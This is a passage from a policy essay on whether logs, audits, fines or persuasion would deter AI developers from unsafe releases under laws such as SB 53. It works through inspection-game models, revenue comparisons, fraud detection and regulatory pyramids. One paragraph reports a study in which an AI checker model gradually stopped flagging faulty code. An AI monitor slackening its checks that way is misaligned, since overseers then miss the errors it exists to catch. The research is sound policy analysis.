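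The Danish result is good evidence that detection after the fact can deter, and it removes the strongest reason for dismissing logs, but it is far from showing that logs would work equally well. Unlike a burglar, who sheds skin cells involuntarily, a company can leave a test out of its log. The men who gave a sample knew that police had it, and may have overestimated what police could do with it. Everyone in the study, registered or not, had already been charged with a crime, and Anker and colleagues warn against applying the result to the whole population. A company differs from the people studied even more than the general population does, since it makes decisions through managers and lawyers and can treat a fine as a cost.

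### The inspection game

Game theory offers a different argument for better detection. In Becker's condition, the chance of inspection is fixed, but inspectors have limited budgets and may stop looking where they find nothing. In an inspection game, a company chooses whether to break a rule and an inspector chooses whether to check. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used such a game between criminals and police to argue that heavier penalties do not change the crime rate.

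Let c be the cost of an inspection, d its accuracy (the chance that it exposes a violation if there is one), and G the value to the inspector of catching a violator. If the company violates with probability v, an inspection brings the inspector v × d × G on average. When this exceeds c, the inspector always inspects, and the company then does better to comply. When it is less than c, the inspector never inspects, and the company does better to violate. The two can be in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing course alone, only where

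v × d × G = c, and therefore v = c / (dG).

The fine isn't in this formula, but it affects how often the inspector inspects. If the company gains B from a violation and pays F when caught, it is indifferent between violating and complying when the probability of inspection, q, equals B / (dF). *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a general version of the game, in which the only equilibrium again has some violation and some inspection.

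The table below takes G as 10, B as 2 and the original fine as 8, all in the same units.

| Case | Inspection cost (c) | Accuracy (d) | Fine (F) | Violation rate (v) | Inspection rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 20% | 50% |
| Fine doubled | 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 20% | 25% |
| Inspection cheaper and more accurate | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 5% | 25% |

Doubling the fine makes violating less attractive at first. The inspector then finds too few violations to justify the expense of inspecting and inspects half as often, so violating becomes as attractive as it was before. A good log could avoid this effect, known as the paradox of penalties, because the inspector would spend less time reconstructing what happened and would miss less. Halving the cost of inspection or doubling its accuracy would each reduce violations to 10%, and doing both would reduce them to 5%.

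This assumes that the penalty is large enough to deter a company that is certain of being inspected, so d × F must exceed B. With a fine of 3 and an accuracy of 0.5, such a company gains 2 from a violation and loses 1.5 on average, so it always violates. Raising the fine above 4 would cut the violation rate from 100% to 20%, a far larger effect than any in the table. Perfect accuracy would also meet the condition, because the expected fine of 3 would then exceed the gain.

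Other theorists doubt that the paradox describes real enforcement. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies and concluded that severity may affect offending. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading, especially for tax evasion, because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For instance, if a tax authority counts the fine as part of its gain from catching a violator (G), a larger fine raises G and lowers the violation rate.

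The paradox also depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often. Illinois will require an audit every year, however few violations the last one found. Because the law fixes the probability of inspection, a larger fine raises the expected penalty, and Becker's condition applies again.

An inspector's incentive to check can weaken in practice, at least among AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write programs and another to expose faulty ones. Under one fixed set of rewards, the second model had less to gain from checking as the first improved, and eventually it flagged almost nothing. Most of the remaining errors then went unnoticed. Human regulators have other reasons to keep checking, such as public pressure after an accident, but a regulator with few staff may also move them to where they find more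 violations.

### The same case for AI companies

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to companies that handle personal data under India's data protection law. It concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the fine, and that a regulator without enough resources will get non-compliance even under a well-drafted law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a sanctioned breach costs 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs, is detected and is sanctioned, the expected loss is 525 million rupees. Compliance is cheaper whenever that chance is above 2.9%.

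That conclusion depends on a maximum fine 25 times the cost of compliance. If the fine and reputational damage together came to less than 100 million rupees, a company would lose less by not complying, even if it were certain to be caught and punished.

*Both eyes open* (2023) argues for this view in the case of AI developers, using a model in which regulators are of high or low quality and the high-quality ones detect more unsafe conduct. Depending on the model's other values, companies may act unsafely under either kind of regulator, act safely under either, or act safely only under a high-quality one. Better detection changes companies' conduct only in the last case, and in the model that change is good for society only if the risk of an AI disaster is high enough.

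## The view that detection matters only if the consequence hurts

In Becker's condition, the certainty and severity of punishment count equally for a risk-neutral company. People who apply economics to law therefore tend to doubt that certainty deters companies more than severity does. They argue that a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, and that better detection achieves little when the penalty is light.

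### Companies and burglars

The usual explanations for why the certainty of punishment deters crime concern individuals. A burglar may act on impulse and give little thought to the later years of a long sentence, whereas a company prepares a release over weeks of meetings, often with lawyers present. A second decade in prison seems to deter much less than the first, but the second $50 million of a fine costs a company about as much as the first. An arrest also brings shame, which a company does not feel.

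A company's managers make the decision, and a manager who earns a bonus for releasing a model on Monday may have left by the time shareholders pay a fine. If the board dismisses managers whenever somebody exposes a violation, those managers will care more about the chance of exposure than about the size of the fine. Raising the chance of detection is therefore most nearly equivalent to raising the penalty when a company passes its expected losses on to the people who decide.

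Even Nagin's case for certainty depends on a consequence, though often an informal one such as a lost job. The sociologist Ernest van den Haag wrote in 1975 that "severity by itself cannot replace certainty. But the reverse holds equally true." Mendes and McDonald quote this remark in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* and point out that the expected punishment is zero if the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction or the sentence is zero.

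Mendes and McDonald also blame a statistical error for the weak effect of severity in research on crime. Many studies add the effects of arrest, conviction and sentence instead of multiplying them, which assumes that a longer sentence deters equally well whether police catch everybody or nobody. In a survey of 39 analyses from 33 studies, they found that models that added the effects almost never showed an effect of severity, while models that multiplied them usually did.

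But their own measure multiplies out to the total prison time served divided by the number of offences, so differences in how many crimes the police record distort it, as they distorted the early studies of certainty. The natural experiments on longer sentences avoid this problem, and most found little effect, but they can't show how well detection deters when the penalty is close to nothing.

### Ten minutes of revenue

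American fines are very small relative to the revenue of the largest AI companies. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $95,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals roughly ten minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois will allow for a later violation equals about half an hour.

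Suppose a company of this size releases a model a week early, in breach of its own safety framework, and gains 1% of a week's revenue, or $9.6 million. If it is certain to pay the maximum fine, it still comes out $8.6 million ahead. The release stops being profitable only if exposure costs the company something else as well, such as customers or staff. Let F be the fine and R these other costs, and assume that the company bears both whenever somebody detects the violation. With B as the gain and p as the chance of detection, the company does better to wait if

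p × (F + R) > B, and therefore R > B/p − F.

R has to exceed $95 million when detection is 10% likely, but only $8.6 million when it is certain. Better detection therefore makes a large difference, but nearly all of it comes from the other costs. If only 16% of detected violations end in a penalty, as in the earlier example, the thresholds barely change, to $96 million and $9.5 million.

The gain of 1% is an assumption, so the table also shows gains ten times smaller and ten times larger. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would have to be for that fine alone to cancel the gain, if the early release also broke a duty under the Act. The maximum is 3% of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

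| Gain from releasing a week early | Other costs needed under SB 53, detection 10% likely | Other costs needed under SB 53, detection certain | Chance of the maximum EU fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a week's revenue ($0.96 million) | $8.6 million | None | 0.06% |
| 1% ($9.6 million) | $95 million | $8.6 million | 0.6% |
| 10% ($96 million) | $960 million | $95 million | 6.4% |

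The maximum European fine could deter on its own even if the company expected to escape it 99 times in 100, at least for the two smaller gains. But regulators may impose much less. With a fine of $150 million, the chance of being fined needed to deter the company in the middle row rises from 0.6% to 6.4%. A fast-growing company may also face a smaller fine because its turnover was much lower in the year the regulator uses to calculate it.

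Revenue is only a rough guide to what a company gains. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter, so each extra dollar of sales brings extra costs. If half of the $9.6 million goes on computing, the other costs needed to deter the company fall to $47 million when detection is 10% likely and $3.8 million when it is certain. The gain is smaller still if customers would have bought the same service a week later, and larger if the early release secures a lasting lead over a rival. The $50 billion is also uncertain because, as Forlini explains, annualised revenue is an informal measure that may extrapolate a whole year's sales from a month's, or even a day's.

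The penalty also depends on how the Attorney General counts violations. An early release might involve three violations, such as a breach of the framework, a misleading statement and a missing document, which would allow a fine of $3 million. It would take ten violations to offset the $9.6 million gain. Under the bill's earlier maximum of $10 million, one violation would have been enough if the company was certain to pay.

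A fixed maximum fine is hardest on the smallest companies it covers. For a developer just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, 1% of a week's revenue is $96,000. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, slightly more than that, so the fine could deter this company even if customers and investors did nothing. The same fine would have almost no effect on a company with 100 times the revenue and probably far more capable models.

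### What exposure costs without a fine

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the fine was never meant to be the main deterrent. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* describes such laws as relying on investors to withdraw capital, customers to leave, and shareholders to demand reform once the public has the information. Staff may also resign, and insurers may raise premiums or refuse cover. If these losses are large, a log that makes exposure more likely could deter a company even where the fine is trivial.

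The article itself is sceptical of this theory, pointing out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples are weak evidence, because nobody knows how much worse things would have been without the disclosures. Its legal objections are stronger. SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under the statute, so they depend on an Attorney General who has hundreds of other priorities. That also weakens the market's response. Investors and insurers care about misconduct partly because it can lead to expensive claims, so they have less reason to react if the law allows few claims.

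Customers can cost an AI company more than $95 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about 20% below its internal target, a shortfall of roughly $12.5 billion a year, or $240 million a week. The report that Forlini cites attributes at least part of the shortfall to the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. But those customers were reacting to a product they didn't like, and one early tester recommended a rival's model for coding. Skipping a biological test doesn't make a coding assistant worse, and customers may even be pleased to get a useful product a week early. If the model later helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought it.

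Investors have more reason to worry about a disaster, because it could destroy the company. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Landymore reports. Investors could easily impose a loss of $95 million, about 0.006% of that value, but nobody would notice it among the ordinary movements of the share price. On 4 December 2026, the day after Nvidia's chief executive appeared before a Senate committee, shares in the chipmaker fell 8% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Forlini attributes the falls in AI shares both to the turmoil around Nvidia and to the news about OpenAI's revenue. A manager deciding whether to skip a test would find it very hard to estimate from such events how much exposure would cost.

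R is therefore the most important number in the calculation and also the least certain. It is probably large when a violation, such as a data leak or a false financial statement, harms the company's own customers or investors. When a violation endangers strangers but has not yet hurt anyone, R could well be below $8.6 million, and then even certain detection would not deter the company in the example.

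### How often companies get away with fraud

Nobody has measured how likely unsafe conduct by AI companies is to be detected, but there is an estimate for accounting and securities fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, concluded that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year.

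Dyck and colleagues estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Suppose investigators find fraud at 3 in every 100 ordinary companies and 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients (these numbers are invented). If fraud was no more common among Andersen's clients to begin with, ordinary scrutiny finds at most a third of frauds. The true share may be lower, because even the closer scrutiny probably missed some. Dyck and colleagues use the word "fraud" loosely, and some of their cases are only alleged.

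The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that earlier research put the share of companies involved in fraud between 10% and 18%, and that the new study estimates the damage at about 1.6% of equity value.

These companies already had to keep detailed accounts and pay an outside auditor to check them. A logging regime would require something similar of AI developers, so the estimate is a reason not to assume that mandatory records make detection nearly certain. If the company in the example faced a one-in-three chance of detection, exposure would have to cost it about $28 million on top of the fine.

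The study doesn't settle whether better detection or heavier penalties would reduce fraud more. Supporters of logs can cite its estimate that two-thirds of frauds go undetected, but supporters of heavy fines can use the same estimate to calculate how much larger the fines should be.

### Multiplying the penalty

The standard remedy in law and economics for imperfect detection is to multiply the penalty by 1/p, where p is the probability that a violation is punished. If a violation does $10 million of harm and the company is punished for one violation in three, the penalty should be $30 million. Each violation then costs the company $10 million on average, which equals the harm to others, so the company will break the rule only when it gains more than others lose. If the state wants to stop the violation entirely, it has to base the penalty on the company's gain instead. A gain of $9.6 million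 and a 10% chance of punishment would require a penalty above $96 million.

SB 53's $1 million penalty is too small to make up for a low chance of punishment. If that chance is 10%, the expected penalty is $100,000, one ten-thousandth of the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

Removing the cap would not be enough, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If releasing a model without its biological test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the company pays only after a disaster, its expected loss is at most 0.001 × $130 billion = $130 million, or 13% of the expected harm. If there is only a 50% chance that a court would hold the company responsible, the multiplier raises the penalty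 to $2 trillion. But the company can't pay more than $130 billion, so its maximum expected loss falls to $65 million.

A larger penalty can't correct this, but better detection and proof can help. If logs made it certain that a court could trace the disaster to the skipped test, the expected loss would double to $130 million. Once the penalty has reached everything the company owns, only its certainty can rise, so certainty and severity are no longer interchangeable. This is probably the best argument for logs within the economic theory, but $130 million is still far below the expected harm.

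The state can do better by penalising the skipped test, without waiting for a disaster. To match an expected harm of $1 billion at a 10% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $10 billion, which OpenAI could pay. The required fine would exceed the company's assets only if the chance of punishment fell below about 0.8%. This approach depends heavily on detection, because a skipped test leaves no victims to complain. It also requires somebody to estimate the chance of a disaster. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the proper fine is $10 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Courts may hesitate to impose the larger fine on such evidence, and the company would have good reason to fight it for years.

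Delay matters most for companies that are spending heavily. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a report that Forlini cites, and was struggling to raise another $20 billion. At that rate it would use up $130 billion in less than three years. A company that fears running out of money has less reason to worry about a fine that will come after it has either failed or become very rich. A high market value does not guarantee payment either, because investors would sell the shares after a disaster, just when the victims needed the money.

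### Leaks that satellites can see

Methane leaks from oil and gas fields are an example of good detection with weak consequences. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and alerts the government or company responsible. Between 2023 and July 2026, it sent more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, which contributed to more than 40 verified repairs. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that only 13% of alerts received any response. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, concluded that inaction is a choice rather than an oversight.

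By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major methane sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would understate the success, because one source can set off many alerts. UNEP's response rate counts sources rather than alerts, as New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains. A source counts as answered once UNEP receives a response about it, even if nobody has repaired it. The rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*.

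Detection is no longer the main difficulty in controlling methane leaks. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, cite a study in which satellites identified leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. Meanwhile, governments have been weakening the consequences. In October 2026, President Trump announced the end of the previous administration's methane rules, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to abolish penalties for the largest emitters. The European Commission proposed delaying its own rules by a year and letting member states suspend the penalties, and the European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay. A government could weaken a logging regime for AI in the same way, by leaving every log in place but dropping the fines.

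Companies seem to respond more often when somebody follows up. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that tracks methane leaks, sent 460 notices to companies in 13 American states in 2026, and about half of them replied. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states differ in their incentives and punishments, and that many lack staff. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make operators reply, provide information and act. The equivalent for AI would be to require companies to respond by a deadline when an auditor finds a missing test, and to have somebody check the response.

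The methane figures are weaker evidence about deterrence than they seem. They measure what happens after an alert, so they leave out any leaks that companies prevented because they feared the satellites. Many of the leaks may also have been legal. Still, New Energy World cites the IEA's finding that methane emissions from fossil fuels showed no sign of falling, so any such prevention has not been enough to reduce the total.

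Weak penalties can't explain all of the unanswered methane alerts. A leaking company loses gas that it could sell, so some repairs would pay for themselves. In Algeria, one alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* lists Yemen, Argentina and Oman among the countries that answer all or nearly all of their alerts. Heavy fines are unlikely to be the reason in Yemen, which has had a decade of civil war. UNEP attributes low response rates in some countries to technical barriers rather than indifference. In those places, providing an engineer, or an official whose job is to read the alerts, may help more than raising the fine.

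## The view that companies need inspection and help more than threats

Threats will not speed up a government that leaves methane alerts unanswered because it has no engineer to send. Some students of regulation think many companies break rules for similar reasons. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed American regulators and the managers of steel foundries, refineries, nursing homes and other regulated businesses. They described three ways to see a company that breaks a rule: as an amoral calculator that expects to profit from the violation, as a political citizen that thinks the rule is unreasonable, or as an organisation too incompetent to comply. Regulators tend to threaten the calculator, negotiate with the citizen and teach the incompetent organisation.

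Becker's condition applies only to companies that weigh the gain from a violation against the expected penalty. Suppose the company in California releases its model on Monday with the biological test unfinished. Its managers may have made that calculation. But its scientists may also have abandoned the test because they thought the questions were worthless, or the safety team may never have heard that the sales team had moved the release forward. A larger fine could change the managers' decision. It might only provoke the scientists into fighting the rule in court, and it would do little to keep the safety team informed of schedule changes, which a shared calendar could do. The Berkeley researchers concluded that enforcement designed for one cause backfires when the violation has another. They didn't interview a representative sample, so their findings can't show how common each cause is.

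A log could help a regulator tell whether a company acted out of calculation, disagreement or confusion. An executive's signed waiver suggests calculation, a scientist's written objection suggests disagreement, and an approval that never mentions the test suggests confusion, although a calculating company could leave the test out of the approval on purpose.

### Mistakes a company would rather not make

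After two decades of testing deterrence theory, Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, concluded that its simplest form explains a small but important part of how companies behave. It does not easily explain why American workplaces became safer after inspections that led to a penalty, even though the size of the penalty hardly mattered. Scholz's explanation is that the inspections alerted busy managers to dangers they had overlooked, which they then fixed to avoid accidents that would have cost far more than the fine.

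Managers are most likely to overlook a danger when its warning signs are rare and hard to interpret. If a developer releases ten models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is a 99% chance that none of them will cause one. The developer will therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from its own experience.

Scholz recommends independent checks by the company, its insurers and a public agency. If the company's own checks miss 20% of dangerous errors and an inspector misses 50%, together they miss only 10%, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones. This can work without the fear of a penalty, but the company has to want to avoid the accident, which is less likely when the victims would be strangers.

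### Persuasion first

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known method for dealing with all three kinds of company, which they call responsive regulation. As they describe it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the regulator begins by persuading, punishes a company that takes advantage of this, and goes back to persuading once the company complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes their model as arguably the most influential recent one of its kind.

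In this view, regulators should try persuasion first, partly because it costs less than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also insult managers who were trying to comply, and lead companies to look for loopholes, which the state then closes with increasingly detailed rules. In fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite often saw for-profit homes agree to expensive improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone.

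Some companies exploit a regulator who only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. These figures are an administrator's impression, but they illustrate how punishing a few companies might keep many others honest.

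Tit-for-tat works on a calculating company only if the two sides expect to meet again. Let V be what flexible treatment saves the company at each release, for instance because the regulator accepts a cheaper test that is just as good. If the regulator discovers a violation, it enforces every rule strictly for the next n releases. With B as the gain from cheating once and d as the chance of detection, the company does better to cooperate if

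d × n × V > B.

Suppose V is $1 million, n is 4 and B is $3 million. A company that is certain to be found out loses $4 million by cheating, which is more than the $3 million it gains, so it cooperates. If the chance of being found out is 50%, it loses $2 million on average, and cheating pays. A regulator who relies on persuasion therefore needs detection as much as one who relies on fines.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking company that deals with the regulator only once. A developer that expects to be either bankrupt or dominant within two years is close to this case, because it has little reason to value the regulator's goodwill beyond then.

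### The enforcement pyramid and a missing risk assessment

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options in an enforcement pyramid, with the mildest and most frequently used at the bottom. The table applies their example of a pyramid to a case in which the company releases its model without publishing the summary of its risk assessment that SB 53 requires.

| Step | What the regulator does | Position under SB 53 |
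|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Asks why the summary is missing and explains what it should contain | Possible |
| Warning letter | Sets a deadline and names the penalty for missing it | Possible |
| Civil penalty | Seeks a fine in court | Up to $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General can sue |
| Criminal prosecution | Charges the company or its managers | The law creates no such offence |
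| Suspension | Halts the business until the company complies | The law gives no such power |
| Loss of licence | Closes the business for good | Developers need no licence |

An official starts by calling the company. If its staff thought that the summary for their previous model covered this one, an explanation and another week may be enough. If they argue that the model is only a minor update, the official can agree with them on what counts as minor and tell other developers. If they promise a summary and don't send it, the official sends the letter, and if the company misses the deadline, the Attorney General sues. Once the company publishes the summary, the official is friendly again, as in the first call.

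Regulators have to increase the threat while a company stalls. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that companies can gain by dragging out negotiations, since delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Under SB 53, California can escalate only to the third of the pyramid's six steps, a fine that the largest developers would hardly notice.

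Lacking a severe penalty is a serious weakness for a regulator on this view, because Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks." Scholz likewise holds that an agency's bargaining power depends on its largest credible threat. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky identified a group of "benign big guns", agencies that could take over a bank or halt production on an oil rig but almost never did. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, so the benefit of holding severe powers in reserve remains a theory.

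A severe penalty alone also does little to deter lesser offences. An agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air can't do so for any but the worst offences, and the station knows this. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but doing so over a late document would be hard to justify if hospitals and banks relied on that model. The regulator can credibly threaten the smaller penalties in the middle of the pyramid.

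Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes breaches if the company's own enforcement fails. Detailed government rules come above that, first with discretionary and then with automatic punishment. SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation in that a developer writes its own safety framework and the state can penalise a breach, but nobody has to approve the framework first.

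### The risk of capture

A regulator who negotiates with companies may end up serving them. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, reports that many commentators see negotiated compliance as an opening for corruption and capture. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing a third party, such as a public interest group, into the negotiations. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the approach, Braithwaite argues that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power."

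California keeps AI incident reports confidential, so an outside group can't easily check whether an official was right to respond with only a telephone call. Giving such groups access to logs would help, but companies would object that the logs contain trade secrets.

### What the reviews of corporate crime found

The main evidence on these questions comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy. They found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishment and regulation affect corporate offending, and averaged the results within groups of similar studies. Nearly half of the effects they analysed concerned environmental violations, and 30% concerned financial ones.

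Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant. Neither number is strong evidence of deterrence. If regulation had no effect and each average were equally likely to point either way, the probability of 16 or more pointing towards deterrence would be about one in nine, and about one average would be significant by chance. The table gives the company-level results for the three treatments most relevant here.

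| Treatment | Type of study | Measure | Effects averaged | Mean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | One point in time | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | One point in time | Mean difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Over time | Correlation | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | One point in time | Mean difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
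| Regulatory policy | One point in time | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Over time | Mean difference | 2 | 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 |
| Regulatory policy | Over time | Correlation | 4 | −0.169 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| Combined treatments | One point in time | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A positive number means less offending, and a result is significant if its interval excludes zero. The mean difference is the gap in average offending between two groups, such as inspected and uninspected companies, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much companies vary. If offending follows a bell curve, a mean difference of 0.871 means the average company in the treated group offends less than about 81% of companies in the other group.

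A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities, such as the number of inspections and the number of violations, move together. Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. The correlation for combined treatments is 0.114, so they account for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending. The difference in scale between the two measures doesn't explain why regulatory policy gives such different results, since a mean difference of 0.871 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 if the groups are of equal size.

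Simpson and colleagues suggest that too much regulation may provoke defiance, though they call this conjecture. A simpler explanation is that agencies send more inspectors to companies they already distrust, and those inspectors find more violations. Inspections and recorded offences would then rise together even if every inspection improved conduct. The review's summary states that no company-level effect of regulatory policy was significant, but its results section reports a significant one of 0.871.

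The results give little support to the view that punishment works best, but they don't show that punishment fails, because the interval from −1.10 to 1.50 is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The results give more support to detection, because Simpson and colleagues define regulatory policy as procedures that make discovery more likely, such as inspections, larger budgets and more staff. However, their categories don't cleanly separate detection from punishment, since the punitive category includes the likelihood of prosecution as well as fines.

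The review gives less support than it appears to for the view that companies need help. There were too few studies of warning letters and other non-punitive measures to average their results. Inspections may work because companies fear being caught or because inspectors point out problems, and the averages can't separate these two effects. A trial could separate them by randomly assigning companies to two groups and inspecting both, but letting inspectors start penalty cases in only one.

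The combined treatments also do not test the pyramid. In many of these studies, researchers merged several influences into one score, for example by adding a manager's estimate of the chance of inspection to the estimated chance of prosecution. That score combines two threats and includes no help, so it cannot show whether persuasion should come first.

The underlying studies are also weak. Most averages rest on fewer than ten studies, few of which could rule out other causes. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments showed smaller effects than other studies, and punishment appeared to deter more in studies without statistical controls. They also found stronger deterrence in older studies for all but one of the groups they examined. Some studies measured only what people said they would do. Even the small average effects may therefore be too high.

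*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a shorter analysis by four members of the same team, used 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment with a significant effect on companies, though the effect was not significant in every type of study. Combined treatments had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections together with cooperation or education. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which maps research on public policy, lists Simpson and colleagues' longer analysis as high confidence but *What Works?* as low confidence.

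Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called the analysis's conclusions credible within the data's considerable limits and thought inspections were particularly important in "driving strong detection-driven deterrence." Braithwaite has an interest in the result, having cited the analysis elsewhere as evidence that responsive regulation works. On this reading, inspections deter companies as well as teach them, which supports logs more than it supports advice alone. Braithwaite also accepts that exactly how to combine punishment and persuasion is still an open question.

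### How well the view fits AI companies

The case for guidance is strongest where nobody yet knows what good conduct looks like. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and experts still disagree about how hard a biological test should be. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An official who has seen five developers run the test could tell a sixth that its questions are too easy, which the developer wouldn't learn from a fine for a missing document. Scholz adds that companies tend to learn too little about the harms of new products, because the company that pays for the research shares the benefits with everyone else.

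This approach requires inspectors who know enough to help. In a nursing home or a foundry, an experienced inspector has usually seen more hazards than the manager has. In frontier AI, most of the expertise is inside the companies, which can pay more for it than a state government can. If inspectors depend on developers to explain every test, regulatory capture becomes more likely.

A company with billions of dollars and a large legal department is also unlikely to be ignorant of SB 53. If it publishes no risk assessment, it more likely disagrees with the requirement or has calculated that ignoring it is worthwhile. It may still be honestly mistaken about what its model can do, or so badly organised that the people approving the release never see the test results. The view fits many deployers better. A small employer that buys screening software may not know that the rules apply to it, and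 a checklist could prevent more violations than a threat would.

One advantage of having few frontier developers is that an agency with a few good specialists could inspect each of them regularly and build the kind of relationship that tit-for-tat requires. Of the measures in the American laws, Illinois's yearly audits will come closest to regular inspection.

Inspectors can also learn things on such visits that no log contains. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the fix. Safety staff at an AI company who have lost an argument about a release date might do the same. Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors who behaved like tough enforcers learned little this way. Staff at AI companies may likewise write down as little as the rules allow if they expect every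 log entry to become evidence against their colleagues.

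## The view that monitoring moves unsafe conduct out of view

A company that expects its log to be used as evidence can behave more safely or continue the unsafe conduct where it isn't logged. Criminologists call the second response displacement. Sceptics of monitoring mostly accept that it reduces the unsafe conduct it covers, but doubt that it reduces the total. A regulator who reads only the log would see the improvement but miss the conduct that had moved elsewhere.

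### Logged and unlogged work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains one cause of displacement. When a worker has several tasks and the employer rewards only those it can measure, the worker puts more effort into the measured tasks and less into the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill pupils for the test and neglect other teaching.

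Suppose the safety team at the company with the Monday release has two jobs. It runs the biological test, which the company must log, and it looks for ways the model could help a hacker, which nobody logs. Let a be the effort spent on the logged job and b the effort spent on the unlogged one. Each unit of either is worth m to the company for its own reasons, such as avoiding an accident, and each unit of logged effort also saves it w in expected penalties. In a simple version of the theory, the total cost of effort is

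(a² + b² + 2kab) / 2,

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two jobs compete for the same people and computers. The company then does best by choosing

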